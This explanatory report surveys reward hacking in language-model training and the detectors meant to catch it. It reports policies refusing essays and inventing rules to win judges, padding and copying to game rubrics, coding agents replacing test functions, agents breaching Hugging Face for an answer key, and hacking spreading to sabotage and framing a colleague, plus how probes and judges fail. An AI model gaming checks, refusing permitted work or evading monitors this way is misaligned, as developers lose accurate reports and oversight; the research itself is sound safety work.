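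The gain over the answer check alone is modest. Two of the three points come from one benchmark of competition problems, AMC. Dr. GRPO, an adjusted form of GRPO that uses no step scores, reached 26.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. Training this model on step scores alone lowered its score by only one point, so the severe damage in the table may not be typical of larger models.

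Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate produced substantially fewer wrong answers with high step scores than training on step scores alone. In one comparison, VeriGate got 1.6% of answers right and training on step scores alone got 1.7%. The scorer used in training gave VeriGate's answers an average of 0.20 and the others 0.51, while a different scorer, Math-Shepherd, scored them 0.14 and 0.03. The researchers conclude that VeriGate improved the reasoning and not just the score. The Math-Shepherd result shows less overfitting to one scorer, but Math-Shepherd is also a learned model, and VeriGate did not get more answers right.

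When training used step scores alone, the high-scoring wrong answers were longer and had more steps than the low-scoring ones. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 should favour short solutions, but the scorer apparently rated elaborate, well-structured text highly enough to outweigh that effect.

### Step scores only when the tests pass

ReCode makes the opposite choice and ignores the reasoning of any program that fails. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write its reasoning and then a program. The reward is

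R = R_format + R_tests + (R_reasoning if R_tests = 1, otherwise 0)

R_format is 1 if the response has the right layout, and R_tests is 1 if the program passes every test. A separate reward model provides R_reasoning, a score from 0 to 1 for the whole reasoning section rather than for each step. To train that model, the researchers had a larger language model write reasoning for programming problems and then produce better and worse versions of it. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

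The score matters most on problems where every program passes, because the policy can still learn from them to prefer better-reasoned solutions. Gating therefore covers these problems, which VeriGate does not, and VeriGate covers those where gating has no effect.

The researchers compared this gate with simply adding the reasoning score. For a response with the right layout, the possible rewards are:

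| Program | Score added | Score gated |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a test | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Passes every test | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

Even when the reasoning score is added, a failing program never earns more than a passing one. But when every program in a group fails, only the reasoning score separates them. In the experiment, the added score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on new problems stalled. With the strict gate, the score rose slowly and performance rose with it. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than adding but worse than the strict gate. These comparisons covered only the first 500 steps of training.

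After full training, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmark scores | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The gated model also produced 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, so its reasoning score did not come from writing more. In mathematics, the same reasoning scorer raised the average across three benchmarks to 51.5%, from 48.0% when only answers were scored.

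The gate worked even though the reasoning score was not very accurate. On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, the scorer gave the good one the higher score 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sound reasoning is also a weak guide to whether a program works. In a sample of about 33,000 solutions, programs passed their tests 27% of the time when a judge rated the reasoning flawless and 23% when it rated the reasoning flawed. Optimizing a policy for such a score on failing programs would therefore do little to help it pass. Among passing programs, the score doesn't have to indicate whether the program is correct, because the tests have already determined that.

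Other comparisons also support the gate, but the gains vary. In *H²R*, accuracy rose from 39.1% without a gate to 41.3% with a soft gate and 45.7% with a strict one. The test set had only 46 problems, so the strict gate's gain was three problems. The check was a language model that compared proofs with a reference solution, so it was less independent than a set of program tests.

Tan and colleagues had a judge score the whole reasoning of each solution to a mathematics problem. When this score was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% and then fell to 2.4% as the policy wrote longer and longer answers, even though the judge had access to a reference solution. Multiplying the score by correctness prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached when correctness alone was the reward.

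They attribute the small gain to GRPO's scaling. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness dominates, and small differences in reasoning quality have little influence. Their method adds two advantages, one for correctness across the whole group and one for reasoning among the correct answers only. The judge's scores still don't affect the reward for wrong answers, but they count for more among the right ones. This method reached 51.3%.

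### Problems that no attempt solves

The gate adds no signal when no solution passes the tests, which may be why ReCode's gated model did no better than the model trained on tests alone on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems. The evidence for this is weak, because a second model, Qwen3-4B, did slightly better on those problems with the gate (12.5% against 11.1%).

VeriGate still acts when every attempt fails, but it then relies on its step scores, the less trustworthy signal. These scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, a standard test set, but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH problems, where many correct solutions received low scores. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the risk because it turns even tiny score differences between wrong attempts into full-sized updates. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a biased scorer can still mislead training when every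 attempt fails.

They also tested the fallback almost by itself, by training the small model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed on every attempt. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 14.9% with the answer check, 23.4% with one step-based score per solution and 24.7% with VeriGate. Training with step scores therefore helped on other problems, even though the model still solved almost none of the ones it trained on. However, the comparison omits the untrained model, so part of the gap could arise because training with the answer check, which provided almost no signal on these problems, made the model worse.

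ReCode's experiment with adding the reasoning score to the reward suggests the opposite, since the policy optimized for that score once failing programs could earn it. The two results are compatible if the score is a useful guide for a short time, because VeriGate needs it only until the first success. If step scores raised the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight attempts gives a signal would rise from 0.8% to 34%, and training would rely increasingly on the answer check. If step scores instead moved the policy away from a solution, no result on that problem would correct the error.

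Some developers limit the influence of step scores in other ways. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the step scores, 44.1% of the agent's runs were cut off before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3% under an outcome reward alone. Gradually reducing the weight brought performance on three types of task back to about the level achieved with the outcome reward alone, and gave a larger improvement on a fourth. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps step scores out of the reward and uses them to choose which verified solutions to train on.

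Another approach makes the problem easier until the outcome check can give a signal. For programs, the check can also award partial credit. Fan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. This distinguishes between types of failure without needing a model to judge them. Combining this reward with ReCode gave the best average on LiveCodeBench, 27.1% against 25.3% for ReCode alone after 400 training steps. But accuracy on the hard problems fell from 9.7% to 6.9%, perhaps because a program that compiles and runs can still be far from a solution.

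In mathematics, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. The method adjusts the length of this opening to reach a chosen success rate, and tests the finished model without any help. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems in 16 attempts. If the opening raised the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, a group of eight attempts would give a training signal 83% of the time instead of 0.8%. The answer check remains the only source of reward, so the policy earns nothing for steps that merely look good to a scorer. But the developer needs a worked solution to every hard problem, not just its answer.

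## Writing, where little or nothing can be checked

Unlike the mathematics problems in the previous experiments, a request for an essay on good habits has no single answer. Two excellent essays may not share a sentence, so a judge cannot write its own essay first and accept only those that match it, as Zhou's judge did with sums. Developers therefore usually rely on a judge's opinion when they train models to write. Some texts contain parts that a program can check, such as the dates in a biography or the statutes in a legal answer, and several groups have tried to base a reward on those parts.

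### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that thinks through an answer before scoring it is harder to fool than one that scores it immediately. Their gold evaluator, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

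The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer their scores were to the gold evaluator's. The judges supplied the reward for three small policies over up to 1,200 training steps. The gold evaluator graded the policies on 1,000 new requests.

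With a non-reasoning judge, most policies eventually earned its top score of 9, but the gold evaluator's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent the fall. With the reasoning judges, the gold evaluator's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

How well a judge agreed with the gold evaluator on existing answers did not predict which of these would happen. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

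| Training judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Gold evaluator's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

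The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with almost identical agreement had opposite results. In a related study, *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) concluded that whether a policy could learn from a program that checks medical claims depended on the spread of verdicts the checker gave during training, not on the checker's accuracy in a separate test.

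### Winning by refusing

The high scores in the last two rows did not come from better writing. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy replied that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected.

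The gold evaluator's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in preliminary runs. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In these tests on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from another model. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard technical requests. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. It had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

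These results weaken the case for using a second judge as a check. A developer who trained a policy on the small reasoning judge, monitored scores from gpt-oss-120b (the gold evaluator) as a safeguard, and confirmed the result on Arena-Hard would see excellent scores from all three. The gold evaluator did not directly set the reward, but the training judge had learned to reason from it, so a trick that raised the training judge's scores was likely to raise the evaluator's too. The other judges in the table support this explanation. Policies trained on them found tricks that did not work on the gold evaluator, so its falling scores exposed the problem. Making a training judge imitate the evaluator more closely can therefore make high scores from the evaluator less informative.

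GPT-4.1's failure is harder to explain this way, since none of the judges had learned from it. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. The Arena-Hard results do not show whether the trick would fool an unrelated judge. The policies built on Qwen models also did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy. A person needs to read only one of these answers to notice that the essay is missing, which is how the researchers discovered the strategy.

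### Dating the start of hacking

Liu and colleagues did not know beforehand which flaws their judges had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. An answer worth 0.4 that contains self-praise gets a reward of 0.9, more than an answer worth 0.8 without it. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers can see when reward starts to come from the bonus instead of better answers.

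They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measurements pass a threshold: the average bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs and take the most common result. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained to follow detailed instructions, they found:

| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking | Score on an instruction-following benchmark |
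|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| A set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 32% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.32 / 0.68), or 0.53. Features with lower ratios took longer to emerge, and the same order held in the three medical-question runs where hacking occurred. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the ordinary score already reinforces features that tend to accompany good answers, so the policy soon produces them often enough to benefit from the bonus. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to forecast such discoveries before training begins.

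Once the policy had found a feature, the share of answers with that feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in almost every run. The set format was the exception, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the set format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. In two of the eight combinations of task and preference, hacking never began during the run.

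Although self-praise appeared last, it left the policy scoring well below even the untrained model, which had scored 31.7. This loss did not show up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted preference. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of these habits.

CHERRL can identify when exploitation begins only for the flaw that the researchers planted. The ordinary score also comes from a language model, so a policy could exploit that model's own biases and appear to improve on both measurements.

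### Judges that misapply a rubric

A rubric is a checklist for a particular request, and it makes a judge's opinion easier to inspect. For a question about a feverish baby, one criterion might be whether the answer names a temperature at which to call a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong if the judge misapplies the criteria or if the criteria omit something important.

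*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measures these two problems separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. To measure misapplied criteria, they identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, repeating this every 25 steps. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three models on their reference panel rejected.

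| Training judge | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the new credit the policy earned was false. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

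The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. A second judge with the same rubric is therefore likely to miss many of the same things, though less often.

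The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without it. This probability rises as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, it tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did, while the training judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training. A developer could use the peak to decide when to stop training. But the measurement compares the policy with its own rubric-guided answers, so it would not reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

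### Rubrics that omit what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by asking the same panel to compare trained and untrained policies with and without the rubric. In medicine, even with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

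The researchers tentatively attribute this to the content of rubrics. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. As training progressed, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

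*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and attributes much of it to how training adds up the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth a point each, six about how urgent a case is and four about general care. An answer that meets only the six scores 0.6. An answer that omits the instruction to call an ambulance but meets the other nine scores 0.9, because points for easier advice make up for the missing instruction. If each group of criteria counts only when the answer meets all of them, the second answer scores 0.4.

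The study's method, ProRubric, groups criteria like this and gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The researchers measured coverage of HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind of score that training optimizes, and also how well answers met a separate set of criteria on which practising physicians had agreed:

| 4-billion-parameter policy | Rubric coverage | Physicians' criteria |
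|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained, criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered about 11 of the 28 points that ordinary rubric training had lost. Some of the improvement came from grouping alone, since grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered slightly more, nearly 40%. The trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one, which could have explained the loss, but cutting its answers by 42% did not help.

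The researchers could also see the problem before training by editing the untrained policy's answers. Under the ordinary rubric reward, naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the score by about one point. The trained policy behaved accordingly, and in one emergency its answer did not mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in.

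*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a score for the look of legal writing and tested it on yes-or-no questions. The score climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The entire drop occurred because the model filled its length limit with rewarded text and ran out of room for the line that should have contained its answer.

Language models applied the physicians' criteria in the table and also served as the panel that judged without a rubric. Neither study had doctors compare the policies' answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The physicians' criteria are the better evidence because physicians supplied medical knowledge from outside the reward.

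### A critic whose claims someone checks

Biographies contain claims that a program can verify, but a long one may have dozens, and checking them all for every attempt requires many lookups. *RLAC* (2025) reduces the number of lookups by using a critic model to pick out one claim as likely to be wrong. An outside program, the validator, then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model writing the biography (the writer) gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Training updates both models, so the critic learns where the writer tends to make mistakes.

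One check can be enough because a biography is fully correct only if its most doubtful fact is correct. If R(c) is 1 when the text meets requirement c and 0 otherwise, the product of all the R(c) equals the smallest of them. So if a critic always finds the requirement with the smallest R(c), checking that one gives the same result as checking them all. In a biography with 27 facts, three of them wrong, checking one fact at random would find an error only 11% of the time.

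Debate can also help a judge, but in debate the judge decides whether the critic is right. Here the standard is Wikipedia, so the critic gains nothing by being persuasive.

For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
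| Check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The critic did about as well as the complete check while using less than a fifth as many checks. Both reduced errors far more than the reward model did. FactScore was both the validator and the source of the final scores, so no separate evaluator confirmed the gain.

Two variations, tested on a smaller model, show which parts of the training mattered. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When they stopped updating the critic, the share reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% achieved with a critic that kept learning. But the writer reached that share by saying less, and its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training. With a critic that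 kept learning, the number rose to 21.6, so a developer who looked only at the percentage would have chosen the wrong version.

The method also works for code. Nobody can list every possible test, so the critic proposes one that the program may fail. Training with the critic raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on a group of benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.6%, compared with 55.9% after training with a fixed set of tests. It ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, partly because it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

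The gain in code was small, and the validator was less reliable than Wikipedia because it depended on an imperfect simulated solution. A frozen critic again became less useful. The share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

### Answers that copy their sources

Search engines and assistants often retrieve documents and write an answer from them. Readers want the documents to support the answer's claims, but even a correct answer may lack that support. As *MedAgent-R1* (2026) points out, a medical model can answer correctly from memory and fabricate its evidence. Some developers therefore reward faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking program judges to be supported by the documents.

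The reward has a loophole. A copied sentence almost always has support, so copying is the easiest way to raise the score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express this as

R = s_own + p × (s_copied − s_own)

where p is the share of copied sentences, and s_own and s_copied are the shares of the model's own sentences and of copied ones that have support. Suppose these are 80% and 95%. An answer with 40% copied sentences then averages 0.86, and one with nothing else averages 0.95, although the model has not become any better at writing from evidence.

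The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. They also tried two common defences, penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying. "Empty" sentences in this table are ones the checker accepts from the question alone, such as one stating that a song came out when the question is about that song. Exact match compares the answer with the expected facts.

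| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

In every version, the reward rose while exact match fell. Without a penalty for copying, the policy reduced its answers to a copied fragment. With the penalty, it stopped copying but declined to answer most questions, and its exact match was the lowest of all. The checker had access to outside information (the documents) that the policy could not alter, but it did not test whether an answer was useful.

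Pham and colleagues' method gives credit sentence by sentence. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it helps answer the question, and the documents support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. GRPO, by contrast, gives every word of an answer the same advantage. One answer in the paper had a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported original one, and GRPO reinforced all three equally. The new method reinforced only the third and discouraged the other two.

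Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the method typically cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported sentences, according to evaluators that had no role in training. People who checked a sample confirmed the drop in errors. However, two judges that compared whole answers rated the trained model's only about as good as the untrained model's.

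### When the gaming moves to omission and style

These results support the objection that, if only facts are checked, a policy may respond by leaving things out or by adding material that is true but useless. With the frozen critic, the biographies got shorter, and the penalty for copying produced refusals. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case in law, where one part of the reward checked that the statutes in an answer were real. Under ordinary GRPO, the score for that part rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task itself rose only from 0.667 to 0.669.

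Padding an answer can raise its reward just as much. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method whose reward is mainly S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.80, and one with 19 supported claims and no others scores 0.95. The policy added supported claims that were irrelevant to the question, because the reward gave relevance little weight.

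The usual measurements can also miss omissions. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model that could either answer factual questions or reply "I don't know." One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, but answered 94% of them correctly when Yue blocked the "I don't know" reply. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because capitals of former states were a small part of the test.

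One reply is to have the reward count what an answer provides as well as what it gets wrong. With a critic that kept learning, the smaller biography-writing model cut its errors from 12.1 to 4.8 and still added correct facts. Pham and colleagues' method increased the number of supported sentences. Yue's experiment avoided the refusals without a judge by rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. In the legal study, changing when the statute reward counted improved performance on the task, even though the policy then received less of that reward.

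Gaming may also do less harm when it shifts from false claims to dull or incomplete ones. A reader is better off with a plain biography than with a fluent one that contains 12 errors. This argument is weaker in medicine, where the omitted sentence may be the instruction to call an ambulance. Grouping the criteria repaired only part of that damage.

For style, there may be no fact to check. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different model families, neither of which saw a rubric, compared rubric-trained policies with untrained ones. On writing tasks, they preferred the untrained policy in 0% and 1.4% of pairs. The trained policy may well have written better, but the researchers had no equivalent of the physicians' criteria to confirm it. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment also won about 90% of their creative writing comparisons.

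## Coding agents that can reach their own tests

Coding agents can often overwrite the tests that check their work. Even if those tests are thorough, an agent that overwrites them can pass without solving the problem. By contrast, a policy that writes biographies cannot edit the Wikipedia articles it is checked against, although that check misses much of what makes a biography good.

Agents can sometimes reach answers that are stored elsewhere. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to retrieve the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions unchecked reward hacking as one suggested explanation.

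### Two sets of tests

Wong and colleagues study the problem on a small scale with Qwen3-4B. The model solves medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. A function runs the tests, and code in the model's answer can replace that function. The prompt includes the function's name but does not mention that it can be replaced. The work extends a 2025 benchmark from the same group, which used the same flaw.

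In the 2025 benchmark, the untrained model exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. On new problems, 79% of the trained policy's answers passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests. A policy trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

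The researchers could calculate these figures because they kept a second copy of the tests where the policy could not touch it. The simplest measure of hacking compares the two sets:

hack rate = share of answers passing the reachable tests − share passing the hidden tests

If 95 of 100 answers pass the reachable tests and 20 pass the hidden ones, the hack rate is the difference, 75%. This measure would miss the 14% of answers that were correct but also tampered with the tests. It can also overcount, because a program with an ordinary bug adds to the hack rate if it passes the reachable tests but fails more thorough hidden ones.

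*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked three ways of detecting cheating against human review: hidden tests, a judge that reads the agent's work, and a program that detects edits to test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. But judges in the earlier experiments became unreliable when agents trained against them, which no agent in this benchmark did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in ordinary coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a judge or human inspection. The program may not recognize exploits that nobody planted.

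If hidden tests are available, the obvious remedy is to use them as the reward. The policy trained without the loophole shows that this works, at least where the tests cover the whole task. But a developer can only close a loophole they know about, so the other remedies are mainly useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A policy that cheats on tests produces bad code, but Anthropic found a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic told a model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents that discussed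 them, such as invented news articles and research papers. It then trained the model on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks. They sabotaged research, for example, according to Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

Two remedies reportedly limited the spread from hacking to other misbehavior in Anthropic's models. One was to penalize every hack, using a detector that made no mistakes. The other, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable and removes that instruction afterwards. The model still learns to hack, but because it has permission, hacking is less likely to become part of a general habit of breaking rules.

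Outside researchers could not tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's private models and training methods, so Golechha and colleagues used four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most training settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither gpt-oss model did.

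The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst cases was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. Most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%, compared with an average of 2.4% on the other five. A comparison model trained the same way but without any working hacks also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

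The synthetic documents may be partly responsible too. In the replication, training on documents about hacks was enough to increase misbehaviour in the two larger models, whereas Anthropic's model did not misbehave more until it learned to hack. Inoculation prompting also gave a different result. A reader of the paper by Golechha and colleagues pointed out that an instruction to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour, though with wide margins of error. Anthropic's finding may still hold for its own models, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and how developers train it.

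Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

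Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to new problems. When the record was blank again, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had watched a cheat succeed and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting a cheating answer protects the result of that task, but leaving the answer where other agents can read it may harm the results of later tasks.

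### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

A developer who suspects a loophole but cannot find it can use a second program to detect signs of cheating during training. When this detector flags an answer, the developer can subtract a penalty from the answer's reward or discard the answer so that the policy learns nothing from it. The 2025 benchmark compared penalizing and discarding with several detectors, using three runs for each combination.

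With a perfect detector, the final hack rate was about 0% when flagged answers were penalized and 0.9% when they were discarded. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Discarding did slightly worse because the detector flagged only answers that passed by cheating. Correct answers that also tried to replace the tests stayed in training, so these attempts became more common.

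The researchers then made the detector worse by reversing some of its verdicts at random, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties still reduced hacking more than discarding did, but they did more harm to the policy's programming ability, because a wrong penalty teaches the policy to avoid honest work, while a wrongly discarded answer only wastes an attempt. One of the three runs that used penalties with the 90% detector still ended in hacking.

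Two realistic detectors gave very different results. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. When the researchers instead used the probe to discard answers, the model hacked in one run. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified hacks with 67% accuracy on examples collected beforehand but only about 50% during training. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

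Probes did worse in the November 2026 follow-up, in which Wong and colleagues ran each setup ten times and trained for twice as long. Most of the policies hacked despite penalties from a probe or a judge, and they solved far fewer problems than a policy trained without the loophole. One likely reason is that the 2025 probe was trained on examples of this particular loophole, while the new one was trained on other kinds of data, as it would have to be if the developer did not know about the loophole. The first probe was also tested in only three runs, too few to establish that it was reliable.

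Detectors with random errors did at least as well as the probe and judge, even when those had been more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% detector by comparing what hacking and honest work earn. An answer gets 0.5 if the code runs and 3 more if it passes the tests, and the penalty is also 3. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The average rewards are then:

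| Detector accuracy | Hacking | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

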